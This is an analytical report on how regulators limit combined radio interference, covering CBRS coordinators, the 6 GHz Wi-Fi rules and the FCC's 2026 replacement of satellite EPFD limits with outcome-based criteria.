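The FCC's *Shared Commercial Operations in the 3550-3650 MHz Band* (2015) created the Citizens Broadband Radio Service (CBRS), which ranks users in three tiers. Incumbents, including Navy radars and satellite ground stations, come first. Companies that bought priority licences at auction come second. Anyone else with an approved device may use the remaining spectrum without an individual licence. Each tier must protect the tiers above it and accept interference from them, according to NTIA's *New First-of-Its-Kind Report Provides Analysis of Early CBRS Deployment Data*. The FCC authorised full commercial service in 2020.

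Before transmitting, a base station must register its location and antenna details with a *spectrum access system*, an automated coordinator run by a private company such as Google or Federated Wireless, and obtain a grant to use certain frequencies at a certain power. It must keep renewing the grant, and the coordinator can respond to any renewal request by ordering it to reduce power, change frequency or stop. These coordinators also keep a running total of interference, whereas the television-band databases only listed vacant channels.

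### The calculation

A coordinator can't measure what each transmitter contributes at a distant receiver, so it predicts the contribution:

1. It takes a set of points where an incumbent or a priority licensee needs protection.
2. For each transmitter nearby, it predicts the path loss to each point, meaning how many decibels the signal loses on the way. It uses the Irregular Terrain Model, a government formula based on distance and the shape of the ground.
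3. It subtracts the loss from the transmitter's power, which gives the power arriving at the point.
4. It converts these figures from decibels into watts, adds them up and compares the sum with the threshold for that point.
5. If the sum is too high, it orders some transmitters to reduce power or leave the channel.

Suppose three rival operators each have one transmitter near the edge of a priority licensee's service area, and the threshold at one point on that edge is −80 dBm, or 10 picowatts (trillionths of a watt). Transmitter A emits 10 watts (40 dBm) and the predicted loss is 117 dB, so its signal arrives at −77 dBm, or 20 picowatts. B contributes 5 picowatts and C contributes 2. The total is 27 picowatts, which exceeds the threshold by 4.3 dB. B and C would each comply easily if they were alone, but A would exceed the threshold even without them.

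The method requires a formula that links each agent's output to its effect at a given place. Radio engineers have had one for decades, and its errors are known. Nobody has an equivalent formula for how much one AI trading agent contributes to a price rise that hurts consumers.

### Dividing the allowance among rivals

The FCC's inquiry into interference temperature did not settle which devices should back off when many together exceed a limit. For the 3.5 GHz band, the Wireless Innovation Forum, an industry standards body, supplied a rule called the *iterative allocation process*. Google Cloud describes it as an algorithm that reallocates resources among the transmitters and adjusts their powers "in an equitable way".

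Equity could mean several things here. One simple iterative method starts with equal shares and divides whatever a transmitter doesn't need among the others. With 10 picowatts and three transmitters, each share is about 3.3 picowatts. C needs only 2, so it keeps its full power and leaves 8 for A and B, or 4 each. B must drop from 5 to 4, and A from 20 to 4.

| Transmitter | Power requested | Predicted loss | Arrives at the point | Allowed at the point | Power granted |
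|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 W | 117 dB | 20 pW | 4 pW | 2 W |
| B | 5 W | 120 dB | 5 pW | 4 pW | 4 W |
| C | 1 W | 117 dB | 2 pW | 2 pW | 1 W |
| Total | | | 27 pW | 10 pW | |

B ends up with twice A's power because less of its signal reaches the protected point. Cutting every transmitter's power by 4.3 dB would also meet the threshold, but A would keep 3.7 watts while C would drop to 0.37 watts, even though C did not cause the excess interference. Equal cuts would also encourage operators to request more power than they need, because a bigger request would lead to a bigger grant. Real transmitters affect many protected points, so the point with the tightest allowance determines a transmitter's power, and some of the allowance elsewhere may go unused.

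This division doesn't require the coordinators to know how valuable each transmission is, which a price on exposure would reveal. But it shares a weakness with the price. Suppose the rule counts transmitters, and A's owner replaces its one transmitter with two half as strong. Four transmitters then divide the 10 picowatts. C still takes 2, and the other three get 2.7 each. A's owner now has 5.3 instead of 4, while B falls from 4 to 2.7. The coordinators have a register of every base station, so they could detect such a split, but to prevent the gain they would need a rule that counts owners.

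### Making rival coordinators' sums agree

Several coordinators compete for customers, and each knows only its own customers directly. If each one let its own customers use the whole allowance, the total would exceed the threshold several times over. The standards body, WInnForum, therefore requires the coordinators to pool their records. Once every 24 hours, they all take a snapshot at the same moment, listing base stations with active grants, the grants, the priority licensees' protected areas and the sensors that listen for radar. Each coordinator then downloads the others' snapshots, updates its copies of the official databases and recalculates. Because they use the same data and algorithm, they should all reach nearly the same answer.

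This works only if the coordinators are honest in their snapshots. A coordinator that left out some of its customers' transmitters would make room for more of them, and the exchange alone would not reveal the omission. The system depends on FCC certification to prevent this. It is still more reliable than having competing radios report their own contributions to each other, because there are only a few coordinators and each could lose its certification.

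### Protecting radar on ships

A Navy radar moves with its ship, so a coordinator can't look up its position in a licence file. Sensors along the coast detect it instead. The sea is divided into *dynamic protection areas*, and when a sensor detects a radar in one of them, the coordinators activate that area. Similar areas enclose some radar sites on land.

For each area, the coordinators prepare in advance a *move list* of transmitters that must leave the radar's frequencies when the area is activated. The patent application *Method and Apparatus for Dynamic Protection Area (DPA) Protection* (Cimpu, 2020) describes a test that compares the estimated total interference at a set of points in the area with an acceptable level. In the example with three transmitters, moving A to another channel would reduce the total from 27 picowatts to 7, so B and C could continue at full power. One operator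 thus loses its channel, whereas the iterative process makes smaller cuts for A and B.

Unlike the access points at 5 GHz, a coastal sensor has no traffic to send, so its operator gains nothing by switching it off. But the sensor needs little radio noise around it, so the coordinators limit interference there too. Network operators near the coast therefore give up some transmit power to protect the sensors as well as the radar.

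Sensors also fail. In April 2026, the FCC's *Expedited Request for Emergency Waiver* (2026) conditionally waived some incumbent-protection rules for Federated Wireless. In July, the company asked for relief from the sensor requirement in areas that Tropical Storm Bertha might affect, according to another FCC order (2026). For each waiver, the FCC must weigh commercial service against radar protection when the sensors are least reliable.

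Path loss varies with weather and surroundings, so the total interference varies too. *Independent Calculation of Move Lists for Incumbent Protection*, a paper from NIST, the US government's measurement institute, explains that the system guaranteed protection in terms of a percentile of the total. A coordinator would simulate the losses many times and keep the total below the threshold in a set percentage of the runs. Because the draws are random, two correct programs can produce different move lists. NIST generated 100 independent lists in a simulation of 22,000 transmitters around San Diego and found that a margin of 1.5 dB, or about 40% in power, was enough to allow for these differences when testing a coordinator. The margin doesn't cover errors in the model that the calculations share.

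### Predicted and measured interference

An instrument on the coast could measure the total for comparison with the coordinators' sum. NASCTN, the federal test network that tested GPS receivers for the Ligado dispute, has a five-year project on how well the sharing system works beside military radar. It planned to measure total emissions near coastal protection areas, and presented this plan to the band's users (NASCTN, 2024). But in its replies to comments on the plan, NASCTN (2024) wrote that directly validating the FCC's rules had depended on extra data sources that "did not come to fruition", and that it would instead use the measurements to study how the system behaves. Outside researchers can now do some of this work because Sanders, Romaniello and colleagues (2026) published a manual for the sensor data, *CBRS Sharing Ecosystem Assessment (SEA)*, but the evidence that the total at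 the radar complies with the limit still comes mostly from calculation.

Single paths are easier to measure. Tusha (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Secondary Coexistence in a Real-World CBRS Deployment*, compared the losses users experienced with the model's predictions and found that the model overpredicts propagation where buildings or terrain block the line of sight. This error protects incumbents but wastes capacity. Tusha also found that the coordinators handle interference among third-tier users poorly. Those users have no right to protection from each other, and a limit on total interference at a radar does not protect them.

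Operators can also reduce how much the protection disrupts their service. Souryal and Nguyen (2019), in *Effect of Federal Incumbent Activity on CBRS Commercial Service*, modelled base stations at different antenna heights. A lower antenna covers less ground but also sends less interference towards the sea, so radar activity interrupts the station's service less often. In some cases this gain outweighed the lost coverage. Here an optimizer that responds to the proxy also reduces the real interference, as it should with a good proxy.

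### The changes of 2024

In June 2024, NTIA's *Promoting Investment in the 3550-3700 MHz Band* (2024) asked the FCC to let coordinators relax the model that protects federal radars. The changes affected the calculation, not the threshold:

- Coordinators had treated every base station as transmitting at full power all the time. They could now assume that it transmits for 80% of the time and that the network carries 20% of its full load. Multiplied together, these give 16%, which lowers the assumed power by 8 dB.
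- They could use the median path loss, which the real loss exceeds about half the time.
- They could add a median loss for clutter, such as buildings and trees, to any antenna no more than 6 metres above the ground and at least 250 metres from the protection area.

The first change alone allows about six times as many identical transmitters under the same threshold. NTIA calculated that 240 million people would live outside the areas where radar can interrupt the stronger class of base station, up from 168 million. Atlanta accounted for 4.2 million of the increase and the Phoenix area for 3.3 million. WInnForum (2024) estimated a reduction of up to 98% in the affected area. Base stations outside that area could check in with their coordinator once a day instead of every five minutes.

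NTIA justified the changes partly by experience with the system and required coordinators to pass new tests before using them. The old assumptions were too strict on average, since no network transmits at full power all day. But the new figures describe typical behavior, and many base stations could still be busy at once. If all of them transmitted at full power together, the total would be 8 dB higher than predicted. Using median path loss can also understate the total. A path 10 dB better than the median delivers ten times the power and one 10 dB worse delivers a tenth, so the two average about five times the median. The clutter allowance also applies to a 6-metre antenna on a bare headland, where there is little clutter. NTIA kept the duty not to cause harmful interference in force, but a Navy operator would have to notice the interference first.

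The next dispute over power concerns newcomers more than radar. Valo Analytica (2026), a consultancy working with one of the coordinators, ran a copy of the coordination software on actual deployment data. It estimated that if 1.3% of base stations (about 5,500 transmitters, by the industry's count) switched to a higher power, users across the band would lose more than 3 terabits per second of throughput. The estimate comes from a model, but the mechanism is plausible because a few strong transmitters can use up an allowance that many weak ones had shared.

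### The 6 GHz band: a limit on each device and no sum

The FCC chose differently at 5.925–7.125 GHz, where microwave links carry emergency dispatch, railway signals and controls for pipelines and power grids. Its 2020 rules opened the band to unlicensed devices such as Wi-Fi routers. Outdoor routers at standard power must check daily with a database that calculates where each may operate while keeping I/N at or below −6 dB at every link's receiver. The FCC (2020) called that figure conservative and said that exceeding it would not necessarily amount to harmful interference. It rejected a limit based on the ratio of wanted signal to interference because the database would have needed details about each link that are missing from licence records.

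The database calculates each router's effect as if no others existed. The FCC saw no need to add these effects together because it thought the danger came from a single router in or near the main beam of a link's antenna, with nothing blocking the path between them. If several routers could interfere, the nearest would "make the others irrelevant". Calculating each router's effect separately also made the system simpler, since competing databases don't have to share records of their devices.

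The argument is reasonable for a narrow beam with few routers in it, but it weakens as the number of routers grows. Ten routers that are each 10 dB weaker than the nearest one together contribute as much interference as it does, which doubles the total. The rule itself also weakens the argument, because the database removes any router that would dominate, and those that remain may all be just below the limit. Four routers at −6 dB relative to the receiver's noise add up to 0 dB, which doubles the noise.

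Most routers never query a database. The FCC let low-power indoor routers use the whole band if they stay below a power limit, listen for a free channel before transmitting, and have no battery or weatherproofing that would make them useful outdoors. AT&T, electric utilities, public safety organisations and broadcasters sued. They argued that some of the hundreds of millions of expected devices were bound to cause harmful interference, and that field agents equipped to find pirate radio stations would not find a router that transmits sporadically inside a home.

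The two sides relied on different kinds of study. CableLabs, a research group funded by cable companies, ran 1,500 simulations of about 800,000 routers around a microwave tower in New York City, drawing power, position and activity from realistic ranges. No router caused harmful interference. AT&T chose six real towers with a direct view of nearby buildings, used worst-case values for nearly every quantity, and found possible interference at all six. When the FCC replaced some of those values with average or more typical ones, possible interference remained at one tower.

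In December 2021 a federal appeals court upheld almost all of the rules. Judge Tatel (2021), in *AT&T Services, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*, wrote that the FCC had promised that the risk would be insignificant, not zero, and that courts owe the agency considerable deference on technical questions. The incumbents had also challenged the assumption that a router transmits only 0.4% of the time, but the court accepted it because CableLabs had taken it from data on 500,000 Wi-Fi access points. The court sent one issue back to the FCC because the agency had not answered broadcasters who said that similar listening rules had failed to protect them at 2.4 GHz.

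The ruling settles whether the FCC reasoned adequately, which is easier to establish than whether the links are safe. Even if the simulation's assumptions are right, no failures in 1,500 independent runs is consistent, at 95% confidence, with interference 0.2% of the time, or about 17 hours a year at that tower. AT&T's cases show that particular towers can be far more exposed than an average one, but not how often the worst conditions occur together. The 0.4% figure comes from observing how people used Wi-Fi. The FCC declined to cap activity, so heavier use would raise the total without breaking any rule.

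The FCC has since allowed more kinds of device. It opened part of the band to very-low-power portable devices in 2023, and a rule that took effect in May 2025 extended this to the whole band (FCC, 2025). The FCC's *Unlicensed Use of the 6 GHz Band* (2026) added portable devices that may transmit at up to 24 dBm, ten times the very-low-power limit. These devices must determine their own location and avoid certain frequencies inside exclusion zones around the links. The zones follow the same method as the existing databases, so their size does not depend on how many devices people buy. The FCC also asked for comment on letting the databases account for signal lost through a building's walls, which would allow some indoor routers more power.

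## Satellite power limits: adopted around 2000, replaced in the United States in 2026

The 6 GHz rules limit each router's emissions but not the total. For satellite constellations, governments limited both the emissions of each constellation and the combined total. At a world radio conference in 2000, they set ceilings on *equivalent power flux density* (EPFD), a measure of exposure that engineers calculate before a constellation starts service. In April 2026, the FCC voted to let constellations serving the United States meet a different test, based mainly on how much service the incumbents lose. The FCC's *Modernizing Spectrum Sharing for Satellite Broadband* (2026) explains the change and answers objections.

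### Why low-orbit satellites disturb fixed dishes

A geostationary satellite circles the earth once a day, 35,786 km above the equator, so it appears to stand still and a fixed rooftop dish can stay pointed at it. Satellites in low orbit, mostly a few hundred to about 1,200 km up, cross the sky within minutes, so an operator needs hundreds or thousands of them for continuous service. SpaceX runs the largest such constellation, Starlink, and Amazon is building a rival.

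Low-orbit and geostationary satellites both send signals to the ground in the Ku-band (here 10.7–12.7 GHz) and in two parts of the Ka-band (17.3–18.6 and 19.7–20.2 GHz). A beam meant for a Starlink customer also reaches the neighbours' dishes, some of which belong to customers of geostationary operators such as DIRECTV, Viasat and SES. A dish rejects most of the energy from the side, but when a low-orbit satellite passes close to the line between the dish and its geostationary satellite, the dish amplifies both signals.

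The constellation's operator can reduce this interference by using fewer satellites at once for the same area and frequency, lowering their power, or keeping a satellite silent whenever it comes within a set *avoidance angle* of the geostationary satellites, as seen from the ground. Each of these measures also reduces the operator's capacity.

### How engineers calculate EPFD

EPFD is the total power that a constellation delivers to a dish, weighted by how well the dish receives from each direction:

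EPFD = 10 × log₁₀ Σᵢ [Sᵢ × G(φᵢ) / Gₘₐₓ]

Sᵢ is the power per square metre that satellite i delivers at the dish within a fixed bandwidth. The satellite is φᵢ degrees away from where the dish points. G(φᵢ) is the dish's gain towards the satellite, and Gₘₐₓ is the dish's gain straight ahead.

Suppose three satellites each deliver the same power S. One is 4 degrees from where the dish points, and the dish has 1% of its maximum gain in that direction. The other two are far to the side, where it has 0.01%. The weighted total is 0.0102 S, and the first satellite contributes 98% of it. If that satellite moved to where the dish points, the total would rise about a hundredfold, or 20 dB.

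Because the satellites move, the total changes from second to second. Each EPFD limit is therefore a curve, which allows a high level for a tiny share of the time and only lower levels for the rest. The curves differ by band and dish size.

The ITU checks compliance by calculation, not by measurement at a dish. The operator files its plans, and ITU staff run them through software that uses a reference antenna. The software also assumes that the constellation always serves a place with the satellite in the worst position, often the one closest to the geostationary satellites. Under FCC rules, an operator had to certify that it would meet the limits, and could not begin service until the ITU had issued a "favorable" or "qualified favorable" finding.

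This made EPFD much easier to administer than interference temperature, which depended on live readings and on restraining many separately owned devices. An EPFD check is a computer calculation based on a filing, and the result applies to one operator that controls all of its own satellites. FCC rules also treat a constellation that meets the limits as having met its duty to protect geostationary networks.

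The limits' long survival is weaker evidence of their quality than it looks because, as the FCC points out, few or no constellations subject to them were operating for most of the period. When large constellations arrived, their operators began to dispute the assumptions in the software. Amazon estimated that the reference antenna overstates the energy a dish picks up from the side by 7.7 dB, a factor of almost six. It also said that no operator would choose satellites by the worst-case rule. Viasat argued that the same rule can underestimate interference, and the FCC left that dispute unresolved.

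### Two limits and the problem of split filings

The limits on signals to the ground apply both to each constellation and to all operating constellations combined. An ITU resolution provides for consultation meetings about the combined signals. But more than 25 years after governments adopted the combined limit, they still have not agreed how to implement it, so nearly all the protection has come from the limit on each constellation.

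A per-system limit depends on what counts as a system. Viasat complained that operators "game" the EPFD regime by relying on several ITU filings, none of which covers the complete constellation or its full effect on geostationary networks. If an operator divides one constellation between two filings and each half just meets the limit, a dish can receive twice the permitted power unless there is an effective aggregate limit. Splitting a constellation harms the incumbent as well as rival newcomers, whereas running two radios under a shared cap harmed only the newcomers.

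The FCC reported the complaint without deciding whether any operator had done this. It rejected Viasat's proposals to repair the EPFD procedure because it intended to move away from EPFD altogether. Viasat made the complaint even though it wanted to keep the limits. The International Center for Law & Economics, which wanted to replace them, likewise told the FCC that the ITU process invites "regulatory gamesmanship".

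### The case that the limits were too strict

To comply with the old limits, Starlink at first had to serve each area with only one satellite at a time on a given frequency. The FCC expects that Starlink could use up to eight under the new rules. It estimated that constellations could increase their capacity in a given area by 100% to 700% without launching more satellites.

Several calculations suggested that this capacity could be gained with little harm to geostationary links. When Amazon modelled the effect of an EPFD-compliant constellation on ten such links, the worst loss of throughput was 0.162% in the lower part of the Ka-band and 0.0148% in the upper part. A US submission to the ITU calculated that geostationary operators would have to place their satellites at least 25 degrees apart in the Ku-band and 46 degrees apart in the Ka-band to protect each other as well as EPFD limits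 protect them. FCC policy lets them operate 2 degrees apart. Viasat objected that interference between geostationary satellites is steady while a constellation's varies, so the comparison gives little more than a sense of scale.

Amazon also reported that, in one study, the EPFD that the ITU method assigned to a constellation was up to 30 dB (a factor of 1,000) below the limit for short-term interference in the upper Ka-band. This gap arises partly because the limit is a curve, and an operator has to design for the one point where its constellation comes closest to it, which leaves the constellation further below the curve everywhere else. A large gap at those other points shows that the curve fits real constellations badly, but not that the limit is too strict at that closest point.

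Even some incumbents agreed with the critics about the upper Ka-band. SES and Telesat, which operate geostationary satellites, told the FCC that the stricter limit there had no good technical basis. SES noted that the limits predate the first commercial geostationary satellite in the band. Viasat defended the stricter limit because it protects very small dishes.

Viasat also argued that constellations had grown quickly under EPFD limits, and that other constraints, including the number of satellites and beams, restricted their capacity. The FCC replied that the limits themselves determine how many satellites can serve an area at once. *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty* (2026) called the old limits a "precautionary approach" and said that few could have foreseen how much the industry would grow.

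Operators also could not bargain over the limits. A constellation had to meet them even if a geostationary operator was willing to accept more interference in return for something else.

### Five measurement campaigns by the regulated company

SpaceX supplied the only field measurements of interference in the FCC's record. It ran Starlink in configurations that exceeded the EPFD limits and recorded the effect on geostationary reception in five countries. In the first campaign, it connected a precise spectrum analyzer to a mass-market terminal from a major geostationary operator and tested avoidance angles of 2, 3, 4 and 6 degrees. It mainly measured how far interference lowered the signal-to-noise ratio.

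| Country | Satellites at once | Avoidance angle | Effect on the geostationary link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romania | 8 | 4° | Signal-to-noise ratio down by less than 0.1 dB on average, or less than about 0.7% of throughput |
| Colombia | 8 | 4° | Negligible average effect; link unavailable for about 0.05% more of the time |
| Jordan | up to 8 | 4° or 4.5° | Minimal average effect |
| Jordan, second setting | 6 | 3° | Ratio down by about 0.17 dB on average |
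| Botswana | up to 8 | 4° or 4.5° | Minimal average effect |
| Nigeria | not given in the order | not given in the order | Similar to the others |

In the second Jordanian setting, a drop of 0.17 dB means interference added about 4% to the noise, an I/N of roughly −14 dB. SpaceX also reported that unavailability rose by 0.0005% in a test with a very small dish, 35 cm across.

These results are good evidence that Starlink can exceed the EPFD limits at some places without much effect on ordinary receivers. But SpaceX had a large stake in the outcome and controlled the constellation during the tests. DIRECTV asked for independent testing, and the FCC answered that its own tests would take time and staff and might not give different results. Some geostationary operators cooperated with SpaceX, and Colombia, Jordan and Nigeria submitted their reports to the ITU jointly with the company, which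 somewhat reduces the concern about SpaceX's role.

The choice of test conditions matters more. All the campaigns were in the Ku-band, although the limits are strictest in the upper Ka-band, where removing them would take away the most protection. Rain leaves less margin for interference, and no campaign lasted long enough to cover a full year of it. The receivers were in the middle of the geostationary satellite's beam, where its signal is strongest. Viasat also wanted tests on links that promise very high availability. SpaceX replied that it had deliberately tested small consumer dishes, because the larger dishes on high-availability links pick up less interference from the side.

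The FCC noted that no incumbent had filed measurements of its own, even though SES and Eutelsat run constellations as well as geostationary satellites. That is a fair criticism of the incumbents' case, but tests of their own constellations would not have shown the effect of eight Starlink satellites, and only SpaceX can put Starlink into that configuration.

### The criteria that replaced EPFD

Under the new rules a constellation's operator should first negotiate with the geostationary operators, and both sides must do so in good faith. Where they don't reach agreement, the constellation has to meet four default criteria:

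- For links that adapt to interference, it may reduce average throughput by at most 3%.
- It may make any link unavailable for at most an additional 0.1% of the time.
- For links that cannot adapt, I/N must be no higher than −10.5 dB for 80% of the time.
- Its satellites must observe an avoidance angle of at least 3 degrees from any geostationary satellite that serves the United States on the same frequencies.

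The first two are outcome limits, and the third is an exposure limit. An adaptive link changes how it encodes data when reception worsens, so it slows down instead of failing. According to Telesat, nearly all geostationary networks in the Ka-band and about 50–60% of those in the Ku-band use adaptive links, but no television broadcasting services in the Ku-band do. A broadcaster sends one signal to a whole region and can't slow it down for a single household.

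The 3% criterion allows more interference on stronger links, whereas a single exposure limit would set the same cap for all of them. In the ideal case, a link whose signal is ten times the noise carries log₂(11), or 3.46, bits per transmission. A 3% loss leaves 3.36 bits, which corresponds to a signal 9.24 times the background. Steady interference could thus add about 8% to the noise, an I/N of −10.8 dB. The same 3% loss would allow 4% more noise if the signal only equalled the noise, and 15% more if the signal were a hundred times the noise.

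An operator must show by calculation that it meets the criteria on every *reference link*, a description of a typical geostationary connection in the United States. In practice, the weakest links therefore determine whether it complies. The FCC adopted 328 reference links, drawing on a list that SpaceX had compiled from ITU data and the FCC's licensing records. SpaceX had left out dishes smaller than 45 cm and terminals on moving vehicles. SES said the moving terminals were common and wanted them included. The FCC replied that the critics had not offered a list of their own, and told its Space Bureau to consider revisions. Operators may have to adjust their constellations if the bureau adds links.

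If a constellation's operator reaches an agreement with a geostationary operator, it can leave that geostationary network's links out of the calculation. An agreement can benefit both companies, but the customers whose reception it affects have no say in it. The default criteria also affect the terms of an agreement, since neither company has to accept less than it would get without one. Incumbents had little reason to negotiate under the EPFD limits, while the operator of a constellation that already meets the current criteria has little reason to offer more protection.

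An avoidance angle of 3 degrees keeps satellites out of the main beam of a 30 cm dish, the smallest that the EPFD limits protect, because that beam is about 5.8 degrees wide. The FCC accepted that an angle can't protect incumbents by itself, because interference also depends on power and the number of satellites. The angle is still the easiest criterion for an outsider to check. DIRECTV has already disputed Starlink's avoidance angle, saying that a target of 4 degrees gives an effective angle closer to 3.5.

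### Absolute and relative unavailability

The FCC had to choose whether to express added unavailability in absolute or relative terms. If interference lowers a link's availability from 99.99% to 99.98%, the link is unavailable for an additional 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year, which is a relative increase of 100%. For a link that starts at 99.5%, the same relative increase would add 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year.

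A relative limit would therefore be extremely strict for the best links and loose for ordinary ones. The FCC preferred an absolute limit because it is more stable, and set it at 0.1% of the time, or nearly nine hours a year. The limit between constellations is 0.4%.

The absolute limit has the opposite problem, because it allows the largest proportional increase in downtime on the most reliable links. If a link that is available 99.5% of the time loses another 0.1%, it is down for a fifth longer than before. A link at 99.99% would be down for 11 times as long, almost ten hours a year instead of 53 minutes, and a customer who pays for 99.99% would notice. The FCC answered that the best links use large dishes, which pick up little interference from the side, so a constellation that stays within 0.1% on the most sensitive link will affect them far less. SpaceX calculated that for 90% of links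 with large dishes the effect would be about 10,000 times smaller than the limit. The FCC also observed that none of the operators worried about their service agreements had put one on the record. Its answer is convincing for large dishes but doesn't help a customer who needs high availability and has room only for a small dish. The FCC left such cases to negotiation.

### Short losses inside a good average

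Eutelsat, another geostationary operator, objected that a 3% average can hide much larger short-term losses. In its example, a customer loses 13.62% of throughput for 1% of the day, or about 15 minutes of what it called "massively degraded service". The average loss over the day is only 0.14%, far below the 3% limit. A link that lost half its throughput for 86 minutes every day would also meet the limit, with an average loss just under 3%. The link would pass the unavailability test too, because a slow link still counts as available.

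The FCC replied that Eutelsat's example assumes the customers of both systems need the full capacity of every available satellite during the same 15 minutes. It also said that the example uses a small 45 cm dish with a pattern relatively open to interference, and that Amazon could not reproduce the figure. The FCC added that an operator facing a realistic risk of such losses can raise the issue in negotiations.

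These replies make the example less likely, but they don't change how an average works. The average also gives every minute the same weight, whether or not anyone needs the link. Home internet use peaks in the evening for customers of both kinds of satellite, so heavy interference and heavy demand may well coincide. A separate cap on losses in the worst hour would answer the objection, but it would give the two sides another number to dispute.

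For links that cannot adapt, the FCC requires interference to stay at or below −10.5 dB for at least 80% of the time. During the remaining time, almost five hours a day, only the 0.1% unavailability limit and the avoidance angle apply. DIRECTV's simulations of Starlink and Amazon's system at six US locations in the Ka-band suggest that the 80% rule is stricter in practice than the unavailability limit. Many configurations met the unavailability limit, but all of them exceeded −10.5 dB for more than 20% of the time.

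### An outcome limit that nobody measures

The new criteria are defined by what customers lose, but operators demonstrate compliance with a model, as they did under EPFD. Results vary widely between models. Eutelsat simulated Starlink in a configuration that complies with the EPFD limits, with one satellite per area and an avoidance angle of 18 degrees. The simulated constellation exceeded both the 3% and the 0.1% criteria on all four Ku-band links examined, which, if correct, would make the new criteria stricter than the old limits. The FCC dismissed the result because no other commenter had suggested this and SpaceX's measurements indicated the opposite.

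The measurements make Eutelsat's result hard to believe as a description of typical links. Amazon's study of a compliant constellation had found losses of at most 0.162%. The two studies used different bands and constellations, but the gap between their results is wide enough to suggest that a modeller's assumptions can determine whether a system passes. DIRECTV found that Starlink's short-term effect more than doubled if each dish always used the highest satellite in the sky rather than a random one. When it revised its simulation of one Oregon site, the added unavailability fell from 0.083% to 0.03%.

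SES argued that nobody could establish in practice whether a constellation was exceeding the permitted losses. The FCC replied that the same was true of the old EPFD limits, and cited SES's own account of a prolonged interference problem under them. This is a good defence of the change, but it also means neither system has a reliable check on what happens after launch. An operator with an approved calculation has legally met its duty to protect every geostationary network. An operator may also begin service while the FCC is still reviewing its calculation, provided it causes no interference in the meantime.

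Outside scrutiny will also be limited. In defending the new method, the FCC wrote that the public would be able to review operators' analyses, but later in the same order it wrote that the analyses need not go on public notice. Geostationary operators can obtain them when they need them to assess interference.

The FCC's estimate of costs and benefits depends on the same models and tests. Its staff put the benefits at $1.6 billion to $19.9 billion and the costs through 2030 at $162,000, which covers the time engineers and lawyers would spend reading the order and preparing calculations. The staff accepted the finding that the criteria protect incumbents well enough, so they counted no loss to incumbents. But the criteria do permit some loss, and even a small loss across millions of customers could exceed $162,000.

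### Why the FCC declined to limit the total

All four criteria apply to one constellation at a time. Three constellations that each reach −10.5 dB at the same dish would together add 27% to its noise, an I/N of −5.7 dB. If they disrupted the link at different times, they could together make it unavailable for an additional 0.3% of the year, or 26 hours. The FCC's staff counted 26 constellations that the rules might affect, though many will never use these bands heavily.

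Several incumbents asked for an aggregate limit. The FCC gave these reasons for declining:

- Nobody knows which of the newly authorized constellations will be built, so a limit might keep out newcomers for fear of interference that never arises.
- A total calculated from worst cases would pile one pessimistic assumption on another. Constellations also have to avoid interfering with each other, which the FCC expects to reduce their combined effect on geostationary links.
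- Governments have been unable to implement the aggregate EPFD limit since 2000.
- The incumbents who wanted a limit had not proposed a figure or submitted studies of combined interference.

The last point is a weakness in the incumbents' case. The expected reduction is less certain because all five of SpaceX's campaigns measured Starlink alone and provide no evidence about several constellations together.

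Uncertainty about who will launch is a reason not to reserve shares in advance, but a regulator can limit the total without reserving shares, as the 3.5 GHz band shows. There are far fewer constellations than transmitters in that band, each constellation is already under central control, and the FCC expects operators to adjust if it adds reference links. Agreeing on how rivals should divide the total would be harder, as the ITU's experience shows. The FCC left that to voluntary discussions and said it might revisit the question if needed. Until then, an operator that could present one constellation as two systems would again get two allowances, unless the FCC refused to treat them separately.

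### Events since the vote

The FCC adopted the new rules unanimously, with no phase-in and no exemption for existing geostationary networks, according to DLA Piper's *FCC modernizes satellite spectrum-sharing rules* (2026). Some incumbents had asked for a transition of up to 18 years. The FCC had already granted SpaceX and Amazon waivers in January and February 2026 to exceed the EPFD limits in the United States. SpaceX's waiver covers the configuration it tested, with eight satellites and an angle of 4 degrees.

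The FCC's Space Bureau asked for comments on the reference links in May, as the order required (FCC (2026)). On 12 June DIRECTV petitioned the agency to reconsider the order (FCC, *Petitions for Reconsideration of Action in Proceeding* (2026)). Most of the order took effect on 13 July, but the FCC indefinitely delayed the two paragraphs that contain the new test, because the White House budget office must first approve the paperwork they require. A similar rule for interference between constellations went through the same review and took effect in July 2025, six months after publication (FCC (2025)). The rules also let operators keep using the EPFD test as an alternative.

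Negotiation does not always succeed. SpaceX and Viasat failed to reach a coordination agreement, according to Jin's Russian news report *У пользователей Starlink могут появиться помехи* (2026). SatNews' *SpaceX Petitions FCC to Block Viasat Satellite Authorization Over Starlink Interference Concerns* (2026) reports that in August 2026 SpaceX asked the FCC to block a Viasat satellite because of possible interference to Starlink, which made the constellation's operator the one seeking protection.

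The EPFD limits still apply outside the United States. ITU rules let a country allow higher levels on its own territory, so the FCC could act alone. But US constellations must meet the limits in Canada, Mexico and any other country that has not agreed to exceed them. The FCC expects operators to do this with narrow beams that they can control closely near borders.

The international rules are unlikely to change soon. At the 2023 world radio conference, the United States and nine other countries in the Americas proposed putting a review of the EPFD limits on the agenda for 2027. The conference refused, but invited technical studies, whose results will go to the 2027 conference "without any regulatory consequences". The studies have moved slowly. At a meeting in May 2025, the responsible ITU group received nine contributions and held four sessions on them, using three for introductions. The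 delegates could not agree on a title for their document. The FCC blamed "delay tactics" and decided not to wait for the international process.

In *A US Agenda for World Radiocommunication Conference 27*, Kane and Scherer (2026) urge the United States to support more modern satellite-sharing rules at the 2027 conference, which China will host. The power limits are not on its agenda, and the conference usually meets every four years, so 2031 is probably the earliest realistic date for replacing the limits worldwide.

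## The DARPA Spectrum Collaboration Challenge: learning radios under a live limit

The Spectrum Collaboration Challenge, a contest run by the defence research agency DARPA between 2016 and 2019, put autonomous radio networks built by rival teams into one band with incumbents that belonged to none of the teams. As often as ten times a second, an incumbent measured the combined interference it received and sent the result to every network that might be causing it. Under the FCC's satellite rules, by contrast, operators use their own models to show compliance, and nobody has to measure the combined interference at a customer's dish.

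### Five networks in one emulated band

*Overview of the Colosseum* (Coleman, McKeever and colleagues, 2019) describes the test bed, which filled a server room at a Johns Hopkins University laboratory in Maryland. It had 128 radio nodes, each a computer with a radio that the teams could reprogram. Cables connected the nodes to an emulator, which calculated how each signal would weaken, echo and shift in frequency on its way to every other node, as if the radios were moving through a city or around a wildfire. Thirty teams from five countries signed up for the challenge, and DARPA awarded more than $17 million in prizes.

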